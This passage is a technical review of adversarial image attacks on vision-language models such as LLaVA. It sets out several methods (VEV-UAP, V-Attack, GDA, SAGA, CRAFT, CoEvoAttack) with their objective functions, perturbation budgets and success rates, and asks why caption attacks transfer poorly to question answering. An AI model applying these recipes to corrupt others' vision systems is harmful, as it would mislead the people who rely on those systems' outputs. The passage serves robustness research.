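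Wang and colleagues tested each term separately on Otter, a vision-language model that uses CLIP, with ten prompts for each of three tasks. They judged the responses by hand and counted an attack as successful if the response did not match the facts. They usually ran the attack for 1,000 rounds with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Short captions | General questions | Detailed questions |
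|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.9% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| End-to-end | 81.2% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Semantics (class token) | 86.0% | 31.5% | 65.7% |
| Features (patch tokens) | 88.4% | 69.8% | 78.4% |
| Relations (patch tokens) | 89.2% | 71.1% | 77.2% |
| Features and relations | 89.8% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| All three | 91.4% | 71.5% | 82.8% |

The clearest evidence for the second explanation comes from comparing the class-token and patch-token attacks. They spoil captions about equally often, but the patch-token attack spoils more than twice as many answers to general questions, such as "Is there a pen in the image?"

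The end-to-end attack does little better than random noise on general questions. It also fails on most of the detailed questions, although one of them asks for a detailed description of the image, which is close to captioning. As in the CroPA experiments, rewording the prompt seems to make the attack fail.

The comparison covers only one model, and the attacks differ in more than their target, since the class-token attack pushes away from a caption and the feature attack pushes away from the clean features. One wrong detail is enough to make a caption count as a failure, so the caption column can't distinguish slight damage from total damage. Wang and colleagues did find a difference in the perplexity of LLaVA's captions, which is higher when a model is less certain of its own words. It rose from 1.7 on clean images to 2.2 under the class-token attack and 4.3 under the feature attack.

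Adding the semantics term to the other two slightly improves results on captions and detailed questions but not on general questions. Wang and colleagues included it because the feature and relation attacks succeeded less often on images with many separate segments, while the semantics attack worked about equally well on simple and complex images.

VT-Attack's unusual results on LLaVA may be due more to how it measures distance than to these three terms. Its feature and relation terms use either Kullback–Leibler divergence or mean squared error. At 4/255, VT-Attack's scores on COCO, VQAv2 and POPE after 150 rounds are within five points of those for the simple patch-token attack with Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both attacks are strong on VQAv2 and weak on the other two, and both lose their advantage on VQAv2 at 2/255.

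If Mei and colleagues ran VT-Attack with Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance measure could explain most of this pattern. The similarity also makes it less likely that the simple attack's surprising VQAv2 score of 33.2 is a misprint. Running VT-Attack with cosine similarity would show how much its relation and semantics terms contribute.

### A universal attack on the middle layers

The patch tokens are the encoder's output, but an attack can also target the vectors inside the encoder. In self-attention, each token has query, key and value vectors. The encoder compares queries with keys to set the attention weights, then uses those weights to mix the values. The values therefore contain the information that passes from one token to another.

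In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested which component of these models is most vulnerable. They used universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every image. For each component, they built patterns that changed it as much as possible in the early, middle or late layers, or in all layers. They then asked the models to name the main object in each image. The table shows how often each pattern changed the answer of LLaVA-1.5 with a 13-billion-parameter language model.

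| Component attacked | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 65.8% | 88.3% | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| Queries | 60.7% | 35.8% | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Keys | 81.4% | 48.0% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Values | 65.5% | 93.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The attack works best on the values in the middle layers. Attacking the values in every layer works far less well, which Kim and colleagues attribute to spreading the attack over components that resist it.

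These results complicate the second explanation because the late layers, which are closest to what the language model receives, are among the worst places to attack. A change in the middle layers can grow as it passes through the rest of the encoder, so the best target may be where a perturbation spreads most easily, even if the language model never receives those vectors. The advantage of attacking values over queries is much smaller on other models. On InstructBLIP, attacking the middle-layer values changed 93.7% of answers, and attacking the middle-layer queries changed 92.3%.

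Their full attack, VEV-UAP, targets the values in layers 14 to 17 of LLaVA-1.5's encoder. They built its perturbation pattern from 200,000 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 16/255, without text or the language model. They compared it with a universal pattern that changes the encoder's final image features. A caption counted as changed if its text similarity to the original caption fell below 0.7.

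| Model | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, final features attacked | VQAv2, VEV-UAP | Captions changed, final features attacked | Captions changed, VEV-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 80.0 | 72.1 | 0.3 | 33.1% | 95.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 75.6 | 69.9 | 46.8 | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.8 | 45.7 | 42.8 | 92.4% | 98.7% |

On LLaVA-1.5, the new target makes a weak attack almost completely successful on both tasks and lowers the TextVQA score from 61.3 to 0.6. Kim and colleagues found that LLaVA often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases under this attack. That helps explain the VQAv2 score of 0.3, since a model that still made sensible guesses would get some yes-or-no questions right. The attack seems to have broken the model's ability to respond coherently, which is different from changing more visual attributes.

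On InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, VEV-UAP changes nearly all captions but lowers VQAv2 scores by only 38% and 46%, respectively. Even with a perturbation budget four times the usual one, attacking the most vulnerable component disrupts question answering less than captioning on these models.

The baseline is also weaker than the undirected attacks discussed earlier. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, VEAttack halves the VQAv2 score at 4/255, whereas the universal attack on the final features lowers it by only a tenth at 16/255. VEAttack can fit its perturbation to each image, while a universal pattern has to work on all of them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an image-specific attack would also do better by targeting the middle layers.

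Even when an attack targets the right component, its transfer to another task can depend on the distance measure. Kim and colleagues attacked the same value vectors on LLaVA-1.5 with cosine distance and with mean squared error. Both attacks changed about 94% of the answers when the model had to name the main object. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with cosine distance but only 33.8% with mean squared error.

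### V-Attack: changing one object on purpose

V-Attack also targets value vectors, but it is not undirected. Nie and colleagues, who presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, designed it to replace one object in the model's responses with another. To turn a dog into a cat, it takes these steps:

1. It takes the value vectors from the encoder's last layer and applies self-attention to them once more, which strengthens the features that related patches share.
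2. It compares each resulting vector $\tilde v_i$ with the word "dog" and keeps those whose similarity is above the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
3. It changes the image so that the selected vectors, $S$, become less similar to "dog" and more similar to "cat".

The objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i \in S} \big[\cos(\tilde v_i, t_{\text{cat}}) - \cos(\tilde v_i, t_{\text{dog}})\big],$$

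where $t_{\text{cat}}$ and $t_{\text{dog}}$ are CLIP's vectors for the two words. The main experiments used a budget of 16/255 and 200 rounds. Nie and colleagues tested 300 COCO images, asking for a caption and then three questions about the chosen object.

V-Attack scored 0.554 on captions and 0.542 on questions when it used LLaVA's own encoder, and 0.504 and 0.453 when it used several other encoders. M-Attack, the strongest earlier method, also used encoders other than LLaVA's and scored 0.370 and 0.363.

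The scores on captions and questions are unusually close for an attack on a vision-language model because every question concerned the object under attack, as Nie and colleagues explain in their supplement. If the attack turns the dog into a cat, both the caption and the answer to "What type of animal is visible?" should change. The questions did not cover anything else in the image, such as the sofa the animal was sitting on. The result suggests that transfer between tasks depends on whether both involve the attribute that the attack changed.

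The score also makes partial damage look like success. A response gets 1 if it mentions only the new object, 0 if it mentions only the original, and 0.5 otherwise. An attack meant to turn dogs into cats would score 0.5 if it made the model call every dog a clock. An average of 0.55 could therefore mean that the attack succeeded fully on about half the images, or that it usually erased the original object without producing the new one.

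Nie and colleagues argue that value vectors contain cleaner information about individual objects than patch tokens do. In their comparison, the same attack did worse on every model and both tasks when it targeted the final patch tokens instead. On LLaVA, this difference may have an additional cause. The encoder's last layer computes its values from the output of the second-last layer, which is also what LLaVA's projector receives. The final patch tokens have passed through one more layer, which LLaVA doesn't use. V-Attack may therefore do better on LLaVA partly because it acts more directly on the language model's input, as the second explanation would predict. This can't explain its lead on models with other encoders.

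V-Attack's choice of layer seems to conflict with the findings of Kim and colleagues, who got poor results from late-layer values. When Nie and colleagues attacked the values in the last four layers together, the scores on LLaVA rose further, to 0.640 on captions and 0.653 on questions. But a universal pattern has to disrupt every image, while V-Attack fits its changes to one image and looks for a particular object, which may be easier to find in the late layers.

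When Nie and colleagues left out the step that finds the tokens matching the object, the question score on DeepSeek-VL fell from 0.636 to 0.463.

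## Third explanation: the perturbation misses the regions the answer depends on

V-Attack's results suggest that it matters which tokens an attack changes. The third explanation is that an attack may change the image features a great deal and still leave an answer unchanged, because the changes fall on parts of the image that the answer doesn't depend on. In the photograph of the bus, an attack could disturb the road and the sky without affecting the model's count of the people.

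Zhang, Zhang and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view in *Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). They studied why perturbations built on CLIP often fail against other models, so most of their evidence concerns transfer between models. But they also tested LLaVA, whose encoder is a version of CLIP.

### Where the encoder and the language model attend

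They compared three maps that give each image patch a number. The first shows how much attention LLaVA's language model gives each patch as it generates text. The second shows attention inside CLIP ViT-L/14 (CLIP-L). The third shows which patches match a written description of the image. For "a red bus at a stop", its highest values should fall on the bus and the stop.

The third map comes from *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), a method that traces CLIP's similarity score for an image and a sentence back to the patches that raise it. One way to check such a map is to delete parts of the input in order of importance and see how quickly CLIP's performance drops. This tests which parts CLIP relies on, but LLaVA may rely on different ones.

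Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between maps in two ways. The overlap is the number of patches in the top 20% of both maps, divided by the number in the top 20% of at least one. The rank correlation uses all the patches and is 1 if two maps put them in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| Maps compared | Overlap of top 20% | Rank correlation |
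|---|---|---|
| LLaVA and CLIP-L | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and text-conditioned regions | 0.223 | 0.325 |

Two unrelated maps would still overlap a little. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derived the expected overlap for a different purpose, to test whether two species occur in the same places more often than chance predicts. If each patch has a probability $p_1$ of being in one set and $p_2$ of being in the other, the expected overlap is

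$$\frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 + 0.2 - 0.04} = \frac{0.04}{0.36} \approx 0.11 .$$

With 256 patches, each set would contain 51. Two random sets would share about ten patches and cover about 92 between them, and 10/92 is again 0.11.

The overlap between LLaVA and CLIP-L is therefore at chance, meaning that the patches that get the most attention inside the encoder are no more likely than others to get the most attention from the language model. This is a problem for PA-Attack, which weights tokens by the encoder's attention.

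The text-conditioned regions match LLaVA's top patches better. An overlap of 0.223 means the two sets share about 36% of their patches, compared with 20% by chance. Most of LLaVA's top patches still lie outside these regions, so a description is only a rough guide to where the language model attends.

### How much of an object has to change

Attention to a patch doesn't prove that the output depends on it. To test dependence more directly, Zhang and colleagues masked most of a dog in a photograph and gave the masked image to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model still recognised a dog, and its attention map hardly changed. They conclude that a few patches, such as a leg or an ear, can be enough for recognition.

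This is a single illustrated example, but it agrees with the earlier finding that LLaVA works reasonably well with half of its tokens masked. It also implies that an attack's changes must both reach the right region and cover it densely enough that no recognisable part survives.

Zhang and colleagues looked for both failures in VT-Attack. In their heatmaps, VT-Attack often changed background patches instead of a person's face, or changed only a few patches on a dog. Across 100 images, its largest feature changes had an overlap of 0.130 and a rank correlation of 0.052 with the text-conditioned regions.

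The overlap is barely above chance, although with 100 images the small difference is probably real. VT-Attack's coverage of the most relevant patches was 0.41. The coverage measure must define a changed patch more loosely than the top 20%, because an overlap of 0.130 means the two sets share only about 23% of their patches. Whether 0.41 is high depends on how many patches count as changed across the whole image.

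VT-Attack fit these regions poorly, yet it damaged LLaVA's VQAv2 answers more than PA-Attack did. The VQAv2 test used a different budget and up to ten times as many rounds, so the changes may have fallen in different places. Still, the result suggests that an attack can spoil many answers without concentrating on the regions that a description picks out.

### Directing the budget to described regions

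The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is the Grounding-Driven Attack, or GDA. "Grounding" is the link between words and the parts of the image they refer to. The attack has four steps:

1. GPT-4o describes the image in one short sentence.
2. Grad-ECLIP marks the patches that match the sentence, and the attack gives those patches a larger share of the pixel budget.
3. A language tool extracts the noun phrases, such as "a red bus", and Grad-ECLIP finds the patches that match each one.
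4. The search pushes the whole image away from the sentence and from its own clean features, and also pushes the patches for each noun phrase away from what they originally showed.

The last part of step 4 is meant to make the damage dense. If $R_n$ is the set of patches that match phrase $n$, and $c_n$ is the average of their clean tokens, the attack maximises

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{n=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|R_n|} \sum_{i \in R_n} \big[ 1 - \cos\big(f(x+\delta)_i,\, c_n\big) \big],$$

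where $K$ is the number of phrases. This works like VT-Attack's relation term, except that GDA groups the tokens by phrase instead of by resemblance.

GDA's feature changes have an overlap of 0.294 with the text-conditioned regions, a rank correlation of 0.599 and a coverage of 0.52. The attack uses Grad-ECLIP to choose where to act, so its better fit to Grad-ECLIP's map is partly by design. Even so, the feature changes and the text-conditioned regions share only about 45% of their top patches, possibly because self-attention spreads the effects of a pixel change to other tokens.

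Each part of the attack contributed to its success on LLaVA's captions. An undirected push on the features spoiled 39.0% of the captions. Adding the push away from the sentence raised this to 44.2%, adding the noun phrases raised it to 48.8%, and redistributing the pixel budget raised it to 55.4%. The rate rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues shifted more of the budget from an even spread to the described regions.

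The last gain may simply come from larger changes to some pixels. The paper's notation defines the budget of 8/255 as an average per pixel. If the background gets less than the average, the described regions must get more, so some pixels there could change by more than 8/255. Elsewhere the paper treats 8/255 as an ordinary upper limit, but the two descriptions are consistent only if every pixel has the same limit. Repeating the test with a strict maximum of 8/255 per pixel would show how much of the gain comes from better placement.

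### Better on captions than on questions

If the third explanation accounts for weak cross-task transfer, directing the attack at the right regions should spoil many more answers as well as captions. Zhang and colleagues tested captions on Flickr30k and questions on TextVQA, with 1,000 samples each and a perturbation budget of 8/255. A caption counts as spoiled if another vision-language model classifies it as no longer describing the image. The table gives percentages, and the undirected attack in it is Attack-Bard.

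| Attack | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, TextVQA | Qwen2.5-VL, captions | Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | Kimi-VL, captions | Kimi-VL, TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.2 | – | 19.4 | – | 8.0 |
| Undirected | 38.4 | 63.2 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 23.0 | 55.8 |
| VT-Attack | 46.0 | 61.6 | 31.4 | 55.6 | 28.2 | 54.2 |
| GDA | 55.4 | 64.2 | 39.0 | 58.4 | 33.2 | 56.2 |

On LLaVA, GDA spoils a larger share of captions than the undirected attack, by 17 percentage points, but its advantage on answers is only one point. On Qwen2.5-VL, the gains are 14 points for captions and 3.4 points for answers. Choosing regions from a description therefore helps mainly with captions.

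That makes sense given how GDA chooses regions. A short description of the bus photograph might mention only the bus and the stop, in which case the attack would put little of its perturbation on the two people. TextVQA asks about text in images, such as signs and labels, which a one-sentence description often leaves out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing regions for each task could make the attack stronger. They did not test this, so the small gain on TextVQA doesn't rule out the third explanation.

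The TextVQA column probably shows all wrong answers, including those LLaVA gets wrong without an attack. Zhang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of correct answers that an attack makes wrong, which should be zero on clean images, but LLaVA's rate on clean images is 51.2%. If the column does show all wrong answers, GDA adds only 13 percentage points to LLaVA's error rate, and the undirected attack adds 12.

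Every attack raises the error rates of Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL by more than 30 points, although none of the attacks used their encoders. The choice of attack makes little difference. Image size could explain this. If the attacked images had the small dimensions that CLIP requires, these two models would have lost the fine detail they normally use to read text. LLaVA would lose less because it always shrinks its input. Giving each model an unattacked image of the same reduced size would test this explanation.

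Image size could also explain why these attacks look weaker than VEAttack on LLaVA. VEAttack removes 72.8% of LLaVA's TextVQA score with half the perturbation budget, while GDA removes about 27% if the column shows errors. If Zhang and colleagues built their perturbations for the 224-pixel version of CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 would have enlarged them to fit its own encoder, and enlarging a perturbation tends to weaken it.

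GDA also leads on captions from commercial models. With three versions of CLIP and random changes to the image during the search, it spoiled 81.7% of GPT-5.4's captions. VT-Attack, with the same additions, spoiled 63.7%. Zhang and colleagues did not try this stronger setup with questions.

### What happens after the main region changes

Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, provide separate evidence that some regions matter more than others. They took a single attack step within one region at a time and measured how much closer it moved the image to a target text. The step tended to have a larger effect in regions that received more attention from Qwen3-VL-8B's language model while it captioned the image.

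They also studied where attention goes when an attack reduces the share of the most attended region. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so the other regions gain what this region loses. If the attack changes nothing else, a region with attention $a$ gains about

$$a \cdot \frac{\Delta}{1 - m},$$

where $m$ is the main region's original share and $\Delta$ is the amount it loses. Suppose the bus receives 50% of the attention and the two people receive 10%. If an attack lowers the bus's share to 30%, the people gain $10\% \times 0.2/0.5 = 4\%$ and end up with 14%.

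The measured gains followed this rule loosely, with a correlation of 0.41 between a region's original attention and its gain. The two were not correlated when the attack changed random regions.

This suggests that attacking the bus in the photograph could spoil the caption while making the language model attend more to the people, which might help it count them correctly. Kwak and colleagues did not ask questions about their images, so this is only a possible link between their finding and poor cross-task transfer.

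The SAGA attack uses this finding to order the regions it perturbs, starting with the most attended and dividing 300 rounds among 30 regions. With the same schedule, attacking the most attended regions worked better than attacking random or little-attended ones. At a budget of 16/255, SAGA made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's captions match the target text on 56% of images, compared with 43% for the best earlier attack. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 67% and 65%. The benefit of choosing regions therefore varies widely between models, and is small on the model that provides most of the evidence about cross-task transfer.

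### One object, four tasks

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, measured whether one perturbed image can fool a model on several tasks at once. Their benchmark, CrossVLAD, contains 3,000 COCO images. For each image, the attacker has to make one object look like something else, such as turning a dog into a cat. The object fills between 10% and 50% of the picture. The model then performs four tasks:

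- Captioning: it describes the image, and the attack succeeds if the caption mentions a cat and no dog.
- Detection: it finds and names all the objects, and the attack succeeds if it finds a cat where the dog is.
- Region naming: given the dog's location, it must answer "cat".
- Localisation: asked to find a cat, it must give the dog's location.

Most studies report a separate success rate for each task, which can hide whether an attack succeeds on the same images in every task. If an attack fools a model on half the images in each of two tasks, the images fooled on both tasks could be half of the total or none. Zhao and colleagues therefore count an image only if the attack succeeds on all four tasks. Their joint success rate is the average of $S_1 S_2 S_3 S_4$ across images, where $S_i$ is 1 if the attack succeeds on task $i$ and 0 otherwise.

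They compared attacks made for each task with their own method, CRAFT, on Florence-2, a model that handles all four tasks through written instructions.

| Attack made for | Captioning | Detection | Region naming | Localisation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 93.5% | 24.1% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 21.3% |
| Detection | 45.1% | 82.7% | 68.3% | 51.8% | 31.6% |
| Region naming | 52.3% | 54.8% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 42.0% |
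| Localisation | 24.4% | 25.7% | 27.7% | 73.6% | 15.3% |
| No single task (CRAFT) | 76.5% | 56.5% | 84.9% | 64.9% | 47.1% |

An attack made for captions almost always changes the caption but usually fails when the model has to name the object at a given location. Of the four attacks, the one made for region naming transfers best. This supports the third explanation, because an attack on region naming has to change the evidence at the object's location, while an attack on captions may succeed by altering patches elsewhere.

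The localisation attack targets the same object but transfers worst, so perturbing the right region isn't enough for an attack to transfer. A model might answer "where is the cat?" by pointing to whatever looks most like a cat, even if it would still label the animal a dog.

CRAFT selects the patch tokens inside the object's bounding box. It then makes them more similar to the text vector for the new category and less similar to those for the original and all other categories. With $F$ for the features of the region, it minimises

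$$\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sim}(F, \text{other categories}) - \mathrm{sim}(F, \text{new category}) + 0.9\big).$$

The loss reaches zero only when the region is more similar to the new category by a margin of 0.9. CRAFT runs for 100 rounds with a budget of 16/255.

CRAFT's average success rate across the four tasks on Florence-2 is 70.7%, but it succeeds on all four tasks for only 47.1% of images. If success on each task were independent of the others, that joint rate would be about 24%, so the outcomes are closely related. Once CRAFT changes what the model sees in a region, the change tends to affect several tasks together.

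Average and joint success were 39.4% and 28.6% on OFA, and 60.1% and 48.5% on UnifiedIO-2, two other models of this kind. At least one of the UnifiedIO-2 figures is slightly wrong, because CRAFT reportedly fooled at least three tasks on 65.2% of images, which together with the joint figure would require an average of at least 61.0%.

Using the region's features makes a large difference to CRAFT. When Zhao and colleagues used the whole image's features instead, joint success on Florence-2 fell from 47.1% to 15.0%. It also fell in the other two versions they tested, from 46.0% to 17.0% with no categories to avoid, and from 32.8% to 25.7% with only the original category to avoid.

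### Searching with many candidates at once

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) extends this approach. Its attack, CoEvoAttack, searches with nine perturbations instead of one, all confined to pixels in the object's bounding box. In each round it improves every perturbation by gradient steps, keeps the best third, and creates new ones by adding noise to the ones it kept or blending pairs of them.

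In the co-evolving part of the method, the attack first runs a similar search for nine text vectors close to the original category, such as "dog". The image search then pushes the object away from all nine and toward "cat".

They use a group because, they argue, several starting points are more likely to include a good one. If each has a 10% chance of leading to a strong attack, the chance that at least one of nine does is $1 - 0.9^9 = 61\%$, assuming the starts are independent. This calculation doesn't show that a strong solution to the attack's objective will affect more tasks.

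An ablation on Florence-2 separates the bounding box from the two searches.

| Attack | Captioning | Detection | Localisation | Average of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, whole image | 62.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 54.4% | 24.6% |
| Ordinary search, box only | 60.1% | 49.3% | 49.3% | 56.3% | 31.1% |
| Text search added, box only | 60.9% | 56.8% | 70.9% | 65.1% | 44.0% |
| Both searches, whole image | 79.0% | 53.1% | 52.6% | 68.5% | 38.5% |
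| Both searches, box only | 70.7% | 61.1% | 62.8% | 69.8% | 44.3% |

With both searches, confining the perturbation to the box lowers success on captions by 8.3 points but raises joint success by 5.8. An attack on the whole image can alter the caption in more ways, but some of them don't affect tasks that depend on the object's location. This resembles the original puzzle, where the perturbation spoils the caption but not the answers. The comparison is some of the best evidence for the third explanation because only the permitted region changes, while the model and the searches stay the same.

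The text search raises joint success from 31.1% to 44.0%, a larger gain than the box provides. Adding the image search raises it by only 0.3 points more, well within sampling error for 3,000 images. Better directions in feature space therefore seem to matter more here than searching with many perturbations.

CoEvoAttack's lead over CRAFT is less certain. Lin and colleagues report joint success on Florence-2 of 44.3% for CoEvoAttack and 35.5% for CRAFT, using a budget of 32/255. But at 16/255, CoEvoAttack reaches 44.1%, and Zhao and colleagues had obtained 47.1% with CRAFT. An appendix table lists CoEvoAttack's joint success as 62.3%, but that figure is its rate for fooling at least three tasks.

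Results at smaller budgets also show why joint success is a useful measure. At a budget of 4/255, CoEvoAttack succeeds at localisation on 63.6% of images but changes the caption as intended on only 1.4%. Its average success rate across tasks is 17.4%, but its joint success rate is 0.8%.

CrossVLAD doesn't include visual question answering, and all four of its tasks concern the same object. An attack that turned the bus into a truck could succeed on all four and leave the number of people unchanged. High joint success therefore shows that a change to one attribute transfers across tasks, as it did with V-Attack, but doesn't measure how many other attributes changed.

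CRAFT and CoEvoAttack also steer the object toward a chosen category, so both use a direction as well as a region. CRAFT works much less well with the direction alone, but neither paper tests the region alone. An attacker could run that test by pushing the features inside the object's box away from their clean values, with no target category, and counting how many answers about the object become wrong.

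## Fourth explanation: the question, the language model and the score hide the damage

A model under attack may answer a question correctly even when the image features no longer contain the relevant attribute. The wording of the question may reveal the answer, the language model may supply it from general knowledge, or the scoring may reward guesses. For example, a model that gets no usable information from a photograph might still answer "two" when asked how many people are waiting for the bus, because small numbers are common answers. The first three explanations rest on the assumption that a correct answer is a sign that the features still contain the attribute.

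Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues gave early evidence for this view in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023, presented at CVPR 2024). They tested LLaVA-1.5 (with a 13-billion-parameter language model), BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, all of which are now old.

The attacks acted only on the vision encoder and made the picture match other texts better than a correct one. For captioning, the correct text was the average of five human captions. For VQAv2 it was an object label, such as "a photo of a sheep", and for the other question sets it was a caption written by LLaVA. The attacks normally used 20 rounds of projected gradient descent at 8/255.

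To score captions, they asked LLaVA to describe each picture and checked whether the caption closest to its description was one of that picture's human captions. It was for 36.58% of clean pictures and 13.1% of attacked ones, a relative fall of 64%. LLaVA's VQAv2 accuracy fell by only 18%, from 78.43 to 64.38, and its ScienceQA accuracy by 4%, from 71.59 to 68.77.

These figures exaggerate the contrast between tasks, because the caption test concerns exactly what the attack targeted, while the questions are often about something else. The attack also works through CLIP's summary of the whole image, which LLaVA doesn't use. With the same perturbation budget but more rounds, the undirected patch-token attack reduces the VQAv2 score of the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B to only 36.3.

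Cui and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the answers stay correct. The first is that the questions often concern something the attack didn't target. In their example, an attack on "a photo of a sheep" makes LLaVA answer wrongly about the sheep but not about the rest of the scene. The second is that text in the prompt helps the model. The first conjecture supports the idea that an attack changes only some attributes, but the second undercuts it, because an answer the model takes from the text is no evidence that any attribute survived in the image features.

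### Question types and guessing

Cui and colleagues also broke down LLaVA's drop in accuracy on VQAv2 by question type. Accuracy fell most on questions such as "what room", "what animal" and "what color", and much less on questions beginning with words like "is", "has" or "can". They say the second group usually concerns peripheral parts of the picture, so they take the result as support for the first conjecture.

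But most questions in the second group have yes-or-no answers, which a model can often guess. If guessing earns 50 points, an attack that removes all useful visual information will still leave a score of about 50. A fairer measure of the damage counts only the part of the score that depends on the image:

$$\mathrm{SRR}_b = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{score under attack}}{\text{clean score} - b},$$

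where $b$ is the score the model would get without the image. With $b = 0$, this is the ordinary score reduction rate.

The correction matters a lot for Google's PaliGemma, whose encoder Pulfer and colleagues attacked at three strengths. The table shows the correction applied to their yes-or-no scores, with $b = 50$.

| Average pixel change (out of 255) | Yes-or-no, ordinary | Yes-or-no, corrected | Counting, ordinary | Other questions, ordinary |
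|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 13% | 27% | 30% | 31% |
| 2.6 | 21% | 43% | 47% | 46% |
| 4.5 | 30% | 62% | 65% | 63% |

The apparent resilience of yes-or-no answers almost disappears. Models can guess some counts and colours too, so a suitable correction would also raise the last two columns, and a difference between question types might return. But a small loss on yes-or-no questions is not by itself a reason to think that the attack left intact what those questions are about.

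### A sentence of context

To test their second conjecture, Cui and colleagues asked each model to name the main object in a COCO picture, using prompts with and without a one-sentence description of the correct kind of object. They repeated this with a strong attack of 40 rounds at 51/255, which changes the picture visibly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Description in prompt | Clean | Normal attack | Strong attack |
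|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | No | 87.51 | 48.25 | 22.58 |
| LLaVA | Yes | 93.74 | 73.62 | 57.06 |
| BLIP-2 | No | 86.47 | 28.64 | 2.98 |
| BLIP-2 | Yes | 97.67 | 87.54 | 94.92 |

The description helps a lot, but BLIP-2's results suggest that it replaces the image instead of helping the model read it. With the description, BLIP-2 does better under the strong attack than under the normal one. Cui and colleagues suspect that when the picture becomes useless, BLIP-2 names the object in the description. Describing the wrong object would have tested this directly, because a model that then named that object would be copying from the prompt.

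Their proposed defence comes closer to a fair test. For each picture, they took 20 object classes, one of them correct, and asked LLaVA separately whether each was present. Each question included a description of its class, so the text favoured none of them. They then picked the class with the highest confidence.

Under the normal attack, this method found the right class for 65.3% of COCO pictures, compared with 5% for guessing. A good deal of information about the object must therefore have survived, even though the attack targeted it. When LLaVA had to name the object in its own words, it was right only 48.25% of the time. The form of the question can therefore hide surviving information as well as damage.

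### When the language model already knows the answer

In *VEAttack*, Mei and colleagues suggest that LLaVA relies less on the image when it answers questions than when it writes captions. They measured how much the output tokens attend to different parts of the input in three layers of the language model.

| Task | Attention to image tokens | Attention to instruction tokens |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 0.10 | 0.35 |
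| VQAv2 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

These figures are presumably totals for each group of tokens, since 256 image tokens with a weight of 0.10 each would add up to far more than 1. The difference in attention to the image is small. The difference in attention to the instruction is larger because a question contains details the model needs to answer it, while a request for a caption is nearly the same every time. Attention weights also don't measure how much an answer depends on the image.

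A better example is a failed attack that Mei and colleagues show in the supplement to the PA-Attack paper. When asked "What color are the zebras on the grass?" about the attacked photograph, LLaVA still answered that they were black and white. Mei and colleagues attribute this to the language model's strong association between zebras and those colours, which can override the damaged image features.

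The question names the animal, so LLaVA could answer it without detecting a zebra. Asking for the colour of "the animals" would remove the hint. Some benchmark questions don't need the picture at all. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives the example "What is the capital of Nebraska?"

### What LLaVA scores with no image

Testing a model without the image shows how much such questions contribute to its score. *MMTok* (2025), a paper on speeding up vision-language models by discarding image tokens, includes results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with no image tokens.

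| Benchmark | All 576 image tokens | No image tokens | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 61.9 | 37.65 | 61% |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 41.66 | 72% |
| ScienceQA | 69.5 | 63.51 | 91% |
| POPE (F1) | 85.9 | 44.64 | 52% |

ScienceQA barely tests vision, which largely explains why scores on it seemed so robust in Cui and colleagues' experiments. *Cambrian-1* (2024) tested a range of models and found a gap of less than 5% between ScienceQA scores with and without the image.

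The TextVQA figure looks strange for a test of reading text in pictures. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) explains that the prompt in LLaVA-1.5's original evaluation includes text that a separate program has already read from the picture. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (2019), which introduced TextVQA, reports that the text read by the program used at the time contained the answer to 30.6% of the questions. If the program reads the clean picture, an attack on the pixels does not change the text in the prompt.

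This probably also explains much of the gap between the clean TextVQA score of 58.2 and the 37.1 that Schlarmann and colleagues measured. The no-image score of 41.66 is higher than 37.1, so it can't serve as a baseline for attacks measured in their set-up. A suitable baseline would be much lower. With a baseline of 10, for example, the undirected attack's score reduction rate on TextVQA would rise from 72.8% to almost 100%.

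*MMTok* doesn't report a VQAv2 score without image tokens. The closest substitute is GQA, which also consists of short open questions about photographs. Using GQA's no-image score directly gives a baseline of 37.65. Assuming instead that LLaVA keeps the same share of its score on VQAv2 as on GQA, 61%, gives 45.3.

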